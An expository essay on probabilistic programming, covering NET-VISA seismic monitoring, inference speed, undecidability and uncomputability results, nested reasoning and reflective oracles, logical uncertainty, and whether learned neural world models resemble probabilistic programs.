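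The model in Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* generates a random number of events, each with a time, place, depth and magnitude. Natural events follow the historical pattern of earthquakes, while man-made ones are equally likely anywhere on Earth. The probability that a station detects each type of seismic wave from an event depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. Each station also produces false alarms at its own rate. The usual query is for the most probable history of events given all the detections.

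In 2009 there were 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4. The UN's automated bulletin missed 27.4% of them and NET-VISA missed 11.1%, a difference of about 4,400 events. Comparisons with dense regional networks showed that NET-VISA also found up to 50% more real events than the UN's human analysts included in their final bulletins. NET-VISA's estimated location for North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013 was 0.75 kilometres from the tunnel entrance.

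These results show that an open-universe model can work well on a large problem. But NET-VISA used an inference algorithm written specially for it, so the results provide little evidence about whether a general-purpose system could have done the same.

Deployment took much longer than planned. In 2015 Russell wrote that the treaty organisation intended to deploy NET-VISA as soon as possible. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the verification working group approved NET-VISA in 2025 as the new starting point for analysts in provisional operations, which are provisional because the treaty has not entered into force. Analysts will still review the automated bulletin before the organisation issues its final one. It is unclear whether the switch took place in 2026.

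### Is general-purpose inference still too slow?

Russell wrote in 2015 that generic inference for BLOG and similar languages "remains too slow", and that most real applications needed proposals designed for the problem. Inference is slow both because each step takes too long and because the walk needs too many steps.

Better software has greatly reduced the time each step takes. In Milch and Russell's experiments, 10,000 steps of citation matching took the general BLOG engine 60 to 99 seconds, while a program hand-written for the task took 12 to 19. The general engine looked up every value in a table and worked out which variables each step affected. A compiler can avoid much of this work by generating code for a specific model. *Swift* (2016) presents such a compiler for BLOG, and Russell cites speedups of more than 100 times from an earlier report on it. He already knew of those speedups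 when he called generic inference too slow.

GPUs have since made it easy to run many walks at once. *Composable Effects for Flexible and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming in NumPyro* (2019) describes a system built on JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. JAX can turn code for one walk into code for a thousand, replacing each operation on a single set of numbers with one on a whole batch. *Efficiently Vectorized MCMC on Modern Accelerators* (2025) notes that the result usually runs as fast as code batched by hand. The GenJAX paper found similarly negligible overhead when it compared its automatic version of an image model with a hand-coded one.

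But a thousand walks don't give a thousandfold speedup, because each has to reach the probable worlds separately. Suppose a walk needs 10,000 steps to get there and we then want 100,000 samples. One walk takes 110,000 steps. A thousand walks run in parallel take 10,100 steps each, which is about 11 times faster even if advancing all thousand by one step takes no longer than advancing one. Adding more walks hardly helps, because each still needs its first 10,000 steps.

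Open-universe models also benefit less from this hardware than fixed-size ones. Batching works best when every walk does the same operations on arrays of the same size, but one walk may have three aircraft while another has seven. A programmer can reserve space for, say, 100 aircraft in every walk, but that brings back the fixed list and its Exists variables. JAX also must recompile a program when its array sizes change. Compiling can take long enough that *Handling JAX* (2026), which compares a new library with NumPyro and another system, measures it separately from running time.

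Many of the fastest methods, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, use the slope of the log-probability to propose distant moves that still fit the data. The number of aircraft can only change in whole steps, so the log-probability has no slope along it. *Optimising Density Computations in Probabilistic Programs via Automatic Loop Vectorisation* (2025), which presents a way to batch a program's loops automatically, notes that discrete variables cause difficulties for methods that rely on slopes.

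The GenJAX paper also compared its system with two others on coin flips, linear regression and image models, all of which have a fixed number of hidden variables for a given dataset. Russell's verdict looks out of date for models like these. It still seems right for models with an unknown number of objects, because faster hardware doesn't improve bad proposals. In the radar example, a hundredfold speedup would not offset even the second coordinate, which makes a good proposal 500 times rarer.

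## What can such programs provably not compute?

Some questions about probabilistic programs have no general solution, and most of the proofs rest on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that applies the test to its own text, then runs forever if the test predicts that it will stop and stops if the test predicts that it won't. The test would be wrong about that program, so no such test can exist.

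### Well-formed models

As Russell notes in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, no algorithm can decide for every BLOG model whether it is well formed, that is, free of cyclic dependencies and infinite chains of ancestors. We can see why by hiding a calculation inside a model. Milch lets modellers write fixed, nonrandom functions in Java, an ordinary programming language. Take any program, and let HaltedBy(n) be true if it stops within n steps, which a computer can check by running it for n steps. Now imagine an endless row of lamps:

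```
Lamp(n)
    if HaltedBy(n) then ~ a fair coin flip
    else = Lamp(n + 1)
```

If the program stops at step 1,000, lamp 1,000 flips a coin and all the earlier lamps copy it, so the model is well formed. If the program never stops, no lamp ever flips a coin, so the chain of copying never ends and doesn't determine a unique distribution. A general test for well-formed models would therefore solve the halting problem.

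The simple tests that do exist reject some valid models. In the radar model, an aircraft's state depends only on its state one step earlier, and counting down from any time eventually reaches 0. A computer can recognise that pattern in the text of the model. A test for this pattern would reject the row of lamps even when the program stops and the model is valid.

### Halting with probability one

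A probabilistic program must halt with probability one to define a valid distribution over its outputs (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2025, *Refuting Equivalence in Probabilistic Programs with Conditioning*). Many researchers had suspected that this is harder to check than ordinary halting, and Kaminski and Katoen (2015) determined exactly how much harder in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*.

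A computer can confirm that an ordinary program halts by running it until it does. But even if a probabilistic program halts a million times in a row, it may not halt with probability one. For that, every level below one, such as 99% or 99.9999%, must have some number of steps within which the program halts with at least that probability. Logicians rank questions by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate in them:

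| Question | Logical form | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Does an ordinary program halt on one input? | there is a step at which it stops | 1 |
| Does it halt on every input? | for every input, there is a step | 2 |
| Does a probabilistic program halt with probability one on one input? | for every level below one, there is a number of steps | 2 |
| Does it do so on every input? | for every input and level, there is a number of steps | 2 |
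| Is its average running time finite on one input? | there is a bound that holds for every number of steps | 2 |
| Is it finite on every input? | for every input, there is a bound that holds for every number of steps | 3 |

Kaminski and Katoen show that halting with probability one belongs at rank 2, and no lower, by building a probabilistic program around any ordinary program Q. The new program flips a fair coin until it comes up tails, counts the heads, and runs Q with that count as its input. Every input has some chance of coming up, so the new program halts with probability one exactly when Q halts on every input. If Q fails to halt only on input 20, about one run in two million of the new program goes on forever, which ordinary testing would probably miss.

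If we had a device that correctly answered every ordinary halting question, we could detect any program whose probability of halting is less than one. We would ask whether that probability reaches higher and higher levels below one until the answer was no. But we still couldn't confirm every program that halts with probability one, because that would take infinitely many yes answers.

Whether a program's average running time is finite is a question of the same rank but the opposite form. In the proof, Kaminski and Katoen's program simulates Q on one input after another and flips a coin after each step to decide whether to continue, so it reaches step x with probability 1/2ˣ. Whenever Q halts on an input at step x, the program does 2ˣ pointless steps, which adds 1 to its average running time. If Q halts on every input, these additions never end and the average is infinite, but if Q gets stuck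 on some input, they stop and the average is finite.

A computer can approach a program's halting probability from below by following all possible runs for longer and longer and adding up the probabilities of those that have stopped. There is no general way to approach it from above. For example, a program might stop immediately with probability 1/2 and otherwise run a deterministic program Q. After a million steps the total may still be 1/2, and no general method can determine whether it will ever jump to 1.

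Proofs are still possible for particular programs. Chatterjee and colleagues' software checks termination automatically, using methods such as ranking supermartingales. A ranking supermartingale is a quantity that can't go below zero and falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average until the program stops. In the one-letter grammar with p = 0.4, the number of unfinished symbols starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 per step on average, so a run takes five steps on average.

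No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they have the same output distribution. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore try only to prove that two programs differ. Their software searches for a quantity whose average provably differs between them. It is guaranteed to find one if polynomials up to a chosen degree are enough for the proof, but a failed search doesn't show that the programs are equivalent.

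### Conditioning on an exact number

Even if a program always halts, conditioning it may be impossible. A computer can condition the dice program on a total of 13 by rerunning it until that total comes up, because the total has positive probability. But even when conditioning is possible, it may take an enormous amount of computation. If a program draws a random string and scrambles it with a function that is easy to apply but hard to reverse, conditioning on the scrambled result amounts to breaking a code.

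Real numbers cause the more serious difficulty. If a position can take any value between 0 and 1, each exact value has probability zero, so conditioning on one turns P(A and B)/P(B) into 0/0. Mathematicians can define conditional probabilities in such cases, but the definitions don't provide a general method for calculating them. Ackerman, Freer and Roy proved in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010) that no such method can exist.

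In a simple example, a program flips a coin. On heads, it outputs a random fraction between 0 and 1, with every such fraction having some chance of being chosen. On tails, it outputs a random real number, which is almost certainly not a fraction. Given the exact number, the coin landed heads if the number is a fraction and tails otherwise. But a computer reads a number digit by digit, and any finite string of digits could be the start of a fraction or of a number that isn't one, so no program can compute the result of the flip from the digits.

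The right answer in this example jumps between 0 and 1 everywhere along the line, but uncomputability does not depend on such jumps. The main theorem gives two random quantities that a computer can sample, where the conditional distribution of one given the other is uncomputable even though it varies continuously (apart from a set of values with total probability zero).

The construction makes the digits of a random number depend on when a program halts. Number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Choose one of them, n, at random, making each number one-fifth as likely as the one before. Then generate the binary digits of a number X one at a time. Each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, except that if program n halts at step k, digit k is 0 with probability 2/3. The computer can produce digit k by running program n for k steps, without determining whether the program ever halts.

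Suppose we observe X and want the probability of each n. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior probability of n by 4/3 if program n halts and the digit at its halting step is 0, by 2/3 if it halts and that digit is 1, and by 1 if it never halts, then rescale the results to sum to one. Say we know that program 0 runs forever. Before we see X, program 1 is 1/5 as probable as program 0. Afterwards, the ratio is 4/15 or 2/15 if program 1 halts, and still 1/5 if it runs forever. Anyone who could compute these probabilities accurately enough to tell the three ratios apart could therefore solve the halting problem.

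Ackerman and colleagues also built a version in which all the densities are perfectly smooth, so the result doesn't depend on the sharp steps in the first version.

### Why measurement error helps

The same paper proves that conditioning becomes computable if the observation is the true quantity plus independent noise with a bounded, computable density. If the true value is u, the density of a reading x is the noise density at x − u. The computer can weight each possible true value by this density and apply Bayes' rule to the resulting averages.

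The construction fails when X is measured with noise, because the noise obscures X's later binary digits. Suppose the measurement error is bell-shaped with standard deviation 0.001. For readings well inside the interval, binary digits after the tenth have almost no effect on the result. Programs that run for more than about ten steps can then be treated as if they never halt, so computing the result no longer requires solving the halting problem.

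The theorem is therefore not an obstacle for most real measurements. Radar positions and seismic arrival times contain errors, and a sensible model includes them. An instrument that reports three decimal places has only finitely many possible readings in any bounded range, and a model that includes the rounding can give each one positive probability. The problem can arise when a model treats a real-valued observation as exact, for instance by requiring two separately calculated lengths to be equal.

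Adding a little artificial noise to such a model gives an answer that approaches the exact one as the noise shrinks, but no general procedure can calculate how little noise is enough for a given accuracy. Such a procedure would make the exact answer computable. Even computable answers can take a long time to compute, and inference remains slow in problems like radar tracking and citation matching.

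### Fast answers to narrower questions

Even with finitely many variables, approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no method is fast in all cases unless a very large class of apparently hard problems is easy. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) nevertheless gives an efficient method that allows for unknown and even infinitely many objects. The method finds bounds that hold in every model consistent with a set of rules, which is a weaker goal than computing the probability in one fully specified model.

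In their example, whenever x, y and z form a love triangle, x and y are at war with probability at least 0.75. Everyone except Antony and Cleopatra is certainly in a love triangle with the two of them. How likely is a war between Octavian and Antony? Let W be 1 if they are at war and 0 otherwise, and let L be 1 if the triangle exists and 0 otherwise. Then

W − 0.75 = W(1 − L) + (WL − 0.75L) + 0.75(L − 1)

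The first term is never negative. The second averages at least zero by the rule about wars, and the third is zero because the triangle is certain. The probability of war is therefore at least 0.75, and the same holds for everyone else in the universe, however many people there are.

The method searches for proofs like this one. It assumes the opposite of the conclusion and looks for a combination of squares and known facts that equals −1 even though its average can't be negative. It treats unnamed people as interchangeable. If no rule mentions more than three variables, three stand-ins are enough to represent all the unnamed people, so with Antony and Cleopatra the computer needs only five names. A rule with three variables then has at most 5³ = 125 instances. A rule with six variables would need six stand-ins and have up to 8⁶ = 262,144 instances.

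Running time grows only polynomially with the number of named objects and rules if we fix the number of variables per rule and the degree of the proof in advance. The degree limits how many quantities the proof can multiply together. Every contradiction is guaranteed to have a proof of high enough degree only if all quantities stay within known limits. Some true bounds need proofs of high degree, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so a failed search at low degree doesn't show whether a bound is true.

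The most serious restriction is that the rules can't express that two random quantities are independent. As in Gaifman's logic, the probabilities of two events then leave a wide range for the probability that both occur. BLOG avoids this by specifying how to build each world. The method of Ge and colleagues is thus useful for checking whether a set of rules guarantees a conclusion, but it can't replace inference in a model like the one for radar.

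### Inference inside inference

Some worlds contain people who are reasoning about each other. We can model a person's reasoning as a query, a program together with a condition, and put one query inside another. Suppose two friends want to meet but can't communicate. There are two cafés, one by the harbour and one by the station, and each friend leans towards the harbour with probability 0.6. A friend who thinks about what the other will do runs this program:

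```
choose(depth):
    place = harbour with probability 0.6, otherwise station
    if depth > 0:
        observe that place = the result of choose(depth − 1)
    return place
```

At depth 0, a friend just follows the initial preference. At depth 1, the friend conditions on meeting someone who follows theirs, so the probability of the harbour is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69. Each further level multiplies the odds by 1.5. The last column shows how many random choices the program makes on average if every query reruns its program until the two places match:

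| Depth | Probability of the harbour | Average random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 860 |
| 20 | 0.9998 | about 144,000 |

A weak shared preference becomes near certainty, but the amount of computation grows by about two thirds with each level. In this case a computer can avoid that growth by calculating the distribution at each level once and storing it. Storing helps less when the friends have private information, because each level then needs a separate distribution for everything the other friend might know.

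Shan and Kiselyov's *Theory of mind and bounded rationality without interpretive overhead* addresses another source of exponential growth. An inference engine often works by imitating a program step by step. If this makes the program run ten times slower, three nested engines make it run a thousand times slower. Shan and Kiselyov's system instead runs ordinary code at full speed and pauses only where the program makes a random choice.

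The main example is a driver who wants to bribe a police officer without risking conviction. Small random logic puzzles stand in for sentences, and a puzzle's solutions are the sentence's possible meanings. The officer looks for meanings with 5 samples and the court with 20. The driver wants a sentence that the officer takes as a bribe but in which the court can find an innocent meaning. When the program simulates both listeners and chooses accordingly, 30% of a bribing driver's sentences are ambiguous, compared with 21% for an innocent driver. The strategy depends on the officer searching less thoroughly than the court, so a model in which everyone reasons perfectly would not capture it.

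### Programs that predict themselves

The café program stops because the depth eventually reaches zero. If each friend instead reasons about a friend who reasons just as fully, `choose` calls itself before it can return anything, and it never halts. Consistent answers exist, but the program can't reach them. If p is the probability that each friend goes to the harbour, then p = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)), which holds when p is 0 (both go to the station) or 1 (both go to the harbour).

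No definite prediction a program makes about its own output can be right if the program then acts against it. Suppose a program predicts whether it will output 1, then outputs 0 if it predicted yes and 1 if it predicted no, so that either prediction is wrong. The same reasoning shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input.

In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a solution called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in a single step. This one answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

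That last clause resolves the contradiction. Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle on whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If the oracle returned yes less than half the time, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to return yes every time. If the oracle returned yes more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to return no every time. The oracle must therefore return yes exactly half the time, which makes the program output 1 with probability 1/2.

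Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle satisfies all these conditions for every program, using a fixed-point theorem much as John Nash did for equilibria in games. But more than one oracle can satisfy them. Suppose each café-goer asks whether the other is more likely to choose the harbour, then goes to the harbour if the answer is yes and to the station if it is no. Both can end up at the harbour with one reflective oracle and at the station with another.

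No computer program can be a reflective oracle. If one were, a second program could contain a copy of it and calculate how likely the copy is to answer yes when asked whether the second program outputs 1, rather than getting just one random answer. The second program would then output 0 if yes was more likely than no, and 1 otherwise. Because this program makes no random choices, the oracle would have to predict its output with certainty, but the output would be the opposite of the prediction. Reflective oracles therefore show that agents can reason about each other without contradiction, but they don't provide an algorithm for doing so.

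### A digit nobody has computed

A probabilistic program represents uncertainty only about its random choices. A program with no random choices has a single trace, which has probability one, so its output also has probability one, even if nobody knows what that output is.

Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, and the discussion below it, gives the example of the last digit of the googolth (10¹⁰⁰th) prime. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so with no further information a reasonable person would give each of those digits a probability of 1/4. A probabilistic programming system would give one of them probability 1, if it ever finished the calculation. BLOG's built-in arithmetic has the same results in every possible world, so evidence can't favor worlds with one last digit over worlds with another. Uncertainty about the result of a fixed calculation is called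 logical uncertainty.

The problem also arises outside pure mathematics. Manfred discusses an example from Soares and Fallenstein, in which an elaborate machine drops a ball into one of several chutes. We may know the machine's design and the laws of physics completely and still be unable to calculate which chute the ball will fall into.

A commenter, jacob_cannell, replied that probabilistic programs can already handle this, because code can be data and so a program can define a distribution over other programs. Programs can do that, but such a distribution expresses uncertainty about which program is running, whereas here we know the program and don't know its result. An approximate method could still give a useful answer. For example, a neural network trained on the last digits of smaller primes would probably give each of the four possible digits a probability of about 1/4. That uncertainty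 would come from the network's limits, because the output of the program it approximates has no uncertainty.

Some methods for logical uncertainty start with every conceivable answer and remove those proved impossible. This works for the even digits, but Manfred objects that for harder questions, searching for proofs becomes as intractable as the original calculation. People also form opinions without proofs. Many believe that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check), partly because decades of searching have produced no fast algorithm for such problems.

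A modeller can always replace the difficult calculation of a prime's last digit with a random choice among 1, 3, 7 and 9, but the program then no longer uses the arithmetic that connects this digit to other facts about the prime. If the program makes a separate random choice about whether the prime plus 2 is divisible by 5, it can generate a world in which the prime ends in 7 and the sum is divisible by 5, which is possible only for a prime ending in 3.

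## Why might a learned world model resemble a probabilistic program?

A program has a finite number of lines, so one that can run for an unlimited time must execute some of them more than once. In *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs*, John Wentworth (2020) applies the same reasoning to models of the world. If a finite description covers an unlimited number of variables, some part of it must cover more than one. A neural network has finite storage, so it can model an open-ended world only by reusing parts of its model.

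The argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish which parts get reused. For example, the description "every variable is a separate coin flip" uses one submodel infinitely often and contains no objects. And if a network only ever encounters up to ten aircraft, its world is limited, and a list of ten is enough. Wentworth also expects reuse because the real world is full of repetition. Much of what we know about one car or tree also holds for the next.

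### A Corvette with a flat tyre

Wentworth sketches a made-up programming language in which a model is a list of named values, each computed from others:

```
quad:
    x        = 4
    constant = 3
    linear   = 2x + constant
    result   = x² + linear
```

Here `linear` is 11 and `result` is 27. The `do()` operator copies the model and replaces some of its values. In `do(quad, x = 2)`, `linear` becomes 7 and `result` becomes 11. In `do(quad, linear = 0)`, `x` is still 4 and `result` becomes 16. The model has no fixed set of inputs, so a programmer can override any value, and whatever depends on it changes too.

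This makes `quad` a template (a reusable description of a kind of thing) and each copy an instance (one particular thing that fits the description). A Corvette with a flat tyre is the Corvette template with one value overridden. The override changes the steering, which depends on the tyre, but not the colour of the seats.

The name do() comes from Pearl's theory of causation, where it stands for an intervention. In the burglary example, hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.3% to about 18%, because conditioning selects the worlds generated by the program in which the alarm rings. If we set the alarm off ourselves, the probability stays at 0.3%, because do(alarm = ringing) changes the program by replacing the rule that connected the alarm to its causes.

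Some interventions, such as a drug that lowers everyone's blood pressure by ten points, change a rule rather than set a value. *Bayesian Causal Inference via Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Witty, Lew and colleagues, 2019) represents such interventions as programs that edit the source code of the causal model.

Models in Wentworth's language can contain random values, which do() draws afresh for each new instance. They can also call other models, including themselves. His longest example is a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, with a noisy voltage at every gate:

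| Model | What it does | Built from | NAND gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | Gives a low voltage only if both inputs are high | Taken as given | 1 |
| XOR | Gives a high voltage if exactly one input is high | 4 NANDs | 4 |
| Full adder | Adds two bits and a carried bit | 2 XORs and 3 NANDs | 11 |
| 32-bit adder | Adds two 32-bit numbers | 32 full adders | 352 |

The code for XOR contains four calls to other models, and the code for the full adder contains five. The code for the 32-bit adder contains two, one for the first digit and one in a rule that covers all the other digits. These eleven calls describe 352 gates, and they would also describe the 11 million gates of a million-bit adder.

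Every gate is still a separate instance. A full adder sends its two input bits to one NAND inside an XOR and to another that helps compute the carry. The two gates have the same template and inputs, but each has its own noise, so their output voltages differ slightly.

A modeller who writes such a program knows the templates from the start, but a learner has to solve the inverse problem of finding the templates in a world full of variations on them and matching each thing to the right template. Wentworth poses this problem but doesn't solve it.

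### What if there had been five more aircraft?

Theories of causation usually assume a fixed, finite set of variables. Ibeling and Icard (2019) drop that assumption in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*. They want to use a single radar model to answer questions such as whether the radar would miss at least one aircraft if there were more than 100. If there were 101, and the radar detected each independently with probability 0.9, it would miss at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰¹, or about 99.998%.

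Their models have infinitely many variables. One might be the position of the 77th aircraft, which takes the value "undefined" if there are fewer than 77. Each variable has a time, a whole number from 0 upwards, and depends only on variables with earlier times. This excludes endless chains of copying like the row of lamps. A single algorithm must also be able to compute any variable from the earlier ones.

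Ibeling and Icard proved that sets of equations that meet these conditions give the same answers to what-if questions as a certain class of programs. The programs need a similar time order and must produce a value for every variable under any computable intervention. Fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway must change nothing. Models written in BLOG and similar languages can therefore be causal models in the same sense as Pearl's equations, although any particular model may still be wrong about what causes what.

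Finding out what affects what inside such a program can be impossible. X influences Y if there is some situation in which changing X changes Y. With finitely many yes-or-no variables, a computer can try every situation. Now let HaltedBy(n) again be true if some chosen program stops within n steps, and suppose that

Y = X if HaltedBy(N), and Y = 0 otherwise

X influences Y only if the chosen program eventually halts, because only then is HaltedBy(N) true for some value of N. This example shows why, as Ibeling and Icard warn, checking for influence may be undecidable in general. Someone could have the full code of a world model and still be unable to determine whether one variable affects another.

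They also ask whether, given the observed blips, two aircraft would have been dangerously close had there been five more aircraft. To answer this, we infer the random choices from the blips, add five aircraft and rerun the program with the old choices unchanged. The original aircraft must keep their positions, which they do if the program stores each position under the aircraft's name, as a memoized function does. If the program instead takes random numbers from one list in order, the new aircraft may use numbers that previously went to the old ones, which would move them. Wentworth's do() redraws everything, so it would also move the old aircraft unless the modeller passed it their positions. To work out what would have happened to a particular aircraft, we need some marker that identifies it in both worlds.

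### Does compression produce reusable parts?

Many people expect learned models to have reusable parts because good prediction requires compression. On this view, the shortest description of a forest describes an oak once and then lists how each tree differs. In *An introduction to modular induction and some attempts to solve it*, Thomas Kehrenberg (2025) tried to turn this idea into a precise procedure and found that compression alone doesn't work.

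Kehrenberg started with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. If patterns in the grid repeat exactly, a program can store each one once as a prototype and replace every copy with a pointer to it. Prototypes can contain smaller prototypes. Searching for the shortest file in this format should find recognisable objects, such as the small ring of live cells called a beehive. But no two oaks have the same arrangement of atoms, so the method would never find the category "oak".

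To allow for inexact copies, Kehrenberg used Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. A prototype P with instances I₁, I₂ and so on then costs

K(P) + K(I₁ | P) + K(I₂ | P) + …

plus a little for each instance's location. The trouble is that, up to small overheads,

K(P, I₁, I₂, …) ≤ K(P) + K(I₁ | P) + K(I₂ | P) + …

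We can join the separate programs into one that first produces P and then uses it to produce each instance. Apart from the code that connects the pieces, the joint program is no longer than the pieces combined, and it can be shorter if they overlap.

Suppose a typical oak takes 1,000 bits to describe and each of three trees takes another 100, of which 40 describe damage from the same storm. Describing the damage separately for each tree brings the total to 1,000 + 3 × 100 = 1,300 bits. Describing it once, as part of the prototype, reduces the total to 1,000 + 40 + 3 × 60 = 1,220. The same reasoning supports moving more and more into the prototype, until the prototype is the whole world and its only instance is an exact copy. That description takes about K(world) bits, and no other division between prototype and instances can be shorter by more than the overheads.

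Kehrenberg next replaced prototypes with functions that generate instances from short inputs. An oak-leaf function would produce an average leaf from no input and stranger leaves from longer inputs. Functions could call simpler functions, and each could add only a limited amount of new code. This limit was meant to force the search to build complicated things in steps, much as people explain flight in terms of lift and control surfaces instead of tracking the air around the whole plane.

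This fails if one of the functions is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The whole world can then be encoded in the interpreter's input, where the limit on code doesn't apply. Limiting the inputs as well would rule out worlds that contain something complicated that doesn't divide into simpler parts. Lowering the limit on code might not help either, because several small functions could together form an interpreter. Kehrenberg concluded that it was probably time to abandon this formalisation, and suggested that discarding uninteresting detail might work better than compressing everything.

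*A theory of incremental compression* (Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi, 2019) proves that dividing a description into parts need not make it much longer. Its method compresses a string by repeatedly finding the shortest function that shortens what is left. For instance, a string that starts with a million ones becomes the number 1,000,000 followed by the rest of the string. The functions found this way share almost no information, and their total length is close to the Kolmogorov complexity of the string. But the paper's definition of a useful function also admits a universal interpreter and a function that contains the entire description. Descriptions with and without parts can therefore be almost equally short, so length can't be the reason a learner chooses one with parts.

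### Why parts might appear anyway

Kehrenberg's inequality concerns only a program's length, not its contents. The shortest program for a forest could still contain an oak function that it calls thousands of times, because repeating the code for each oak would make the program longer.

*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) makes this more precise by dividing a description into a library of reusable patterns and the remaining details. Suppose a block of code is 100 symbols long, and turning it into a function adds 20 symbols for the definition and 10 for each call. The function makes the program longer if the block occurs once (130 symbols instead of 100) but shorter if it occurs twice (140 instead of 200). So if two programs each contain the block once, defining the function would lengthen either program alone but shorten the combined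 program.

Elmoznino and colleagues measure this gain as K(library of the whole | libraries of the parts). It is close to zero for two unrelated programs, because the library of the whole is just their two libraries together, and for a second program that uses only functions the first already had. When they searched for strings and images that scored high at several scales, the results had visibly nested patterns. Their measure shows when reuse helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find the library, since training adjusts weights step by step and does not search for the shortest program.

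Some evidence suggests that training at least moves networks in that direction. In *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the complexity of the weights in 200 trained networks. They report that training makes weights simpler and more repetitive than at the start, though repeated blocks of weights are still very different from a concept of an oak.

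A learned world model might also have separate parts because they make it easier to correct. *What program structures enable efficient induction?* (2024) points out that when a modular model makes a wrong prediction, probably only a small part of it is responsible. If a radar produces more false alarms than expected, the operator can change the model's false-alarm rate without changing the part that describes aircraft. By contrast, when an observation is added, the shortest program that fits the data may look nothing like the previous one. Ease of correction seems a better argument for parts than compression when a network has to keep learning in a changing world. But nobody has formalized it as a theorem, and it is weaker for a network that is trained only once.

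### Attempts to build such models

*Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes using compression to produce a world model that people can read. It would search for the shortest description of a large and varied dataset in a language people already understand, such as Python. Ruthenis expects that description to define its concepts in small steps, each simple given the earlier ones, because an opaque network would take longer to describe, with every weight listed separately. People seem to understand biology or the economy in such steps despite their limited working memory. They also leave out most of the detail. For example, to predict how an economic crisis will affect one company, people need a rough model of the economy and a more detailed model of that company, but not of every other company.

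Much of the difficulty is that the same concept can apply to different data at different times. A glider in the Game of Life is a pattern that moves across the grid, so a learner has to recognise it wherever it appears rather than in a fixed set of cells. But the learner needs many examples of gliders to learn the concept, and it needs the concept to find those examples. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for solving this problem. Kehrenberg's interpreter is also a problem for the plan, because one can define an interpreter in a few readable steps and then use it to run an unreadable program.

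*Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-Ended Learning Agents* (Da Costa, 2024) starts instead from a restricted format, Bayesian networks in which each variable depends on few others. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) narrows this to two building blocks. A hidden Markov model jumps between a limited number of hidden states and produces an observation from each. A switching linear system moves smoothly according to one simple rule and sometimes changes to another, as a ball does when it hits the floor.

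Ten variables can form more than a trillion networks, even if we ignore the variables' names. Da Costa and colleagues avoid searching through them by fixing most of the structure and choosing only four depths: how many time steps the model covers, how many levels of abstraction it has, how many independent factors it tracks (such as colour and position), and how many orders of motion it includes (such as velocity and acceleration). If each depth ranged from 1 to 10, there would be 10,000 combinations.

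Da Costa and colleagues cite a model of this type that played simple Atari-style games about as well as leading neural systems while using far fewer parameters. But in the robotics and behavioural studies they review, people designed the structure by hand. Learning structure and parameters together at scale is still unsolved, and Da Costa and colleagues list open-ended learning as future work. These models reuse one rule at every time step, but each has a definite number of levels, so they don't yet have the unlimited nesting of a recursive program.

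### Four predictions about trained networks

If a neural network has learned something like a probabilistic program, researchers should be able to find signs of it by changing the network's internal activity or weights and observing how its predictions change.

| Prediction | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared templates with separate instances | Changing the rule for how aircraft turn affects every aircraft, while changing one aircraft's position affects only that aircraft and whatever it interacts with | Separate rules for the first, second and third aircraft, which researchers can change independently |
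| Markers of identity that can be reassigned | Swapping the markers of two aircraft swaps all their properties together | Properties tied permanently to a place on the screen or a position in the text, with no marker that moves them together |
| Detail computed on demand | The state of a car's tyres appears in the network only when something depends on it, and then stays the same | Every detail worked out in advance, or a new answer each time the same question comes up |
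| One mechanism reused at every depth | Disabling whatever handles a clause inside a clause disrupts nesting at all depths | Separate mechanisms for each depth, and sudden failure just beyond the deepest nesting in the training data |

Shared templates are evidence of learning only if the designer didn't build them in. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so finding the same weights used at two positions shows nothing about what it learned. It would be more informative to find a rule that still applies to an object when its position changes, or one that two objects share when the network could have learned a separate rule for each.

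A test of identity markers has to use objects that trade places. If the aircraft on the left is always the one the text mentions first, a marker that means "first-mentioned" gives the same results as one that means "left", and a permanent slot can look like a reassignable name.

The prediction that a network computes details on demand is the hardest to test. Failing to find the state of the tyres in the network's activity doesn't prove that it is absent, because the network may encode it in a way that the researchers didn't look for. A more practical test is to check for consistency, since a program that memoizes such details will give compatible answers to later questions, including indirect ones, such as how the car with the flat tyre will handle on a bend.

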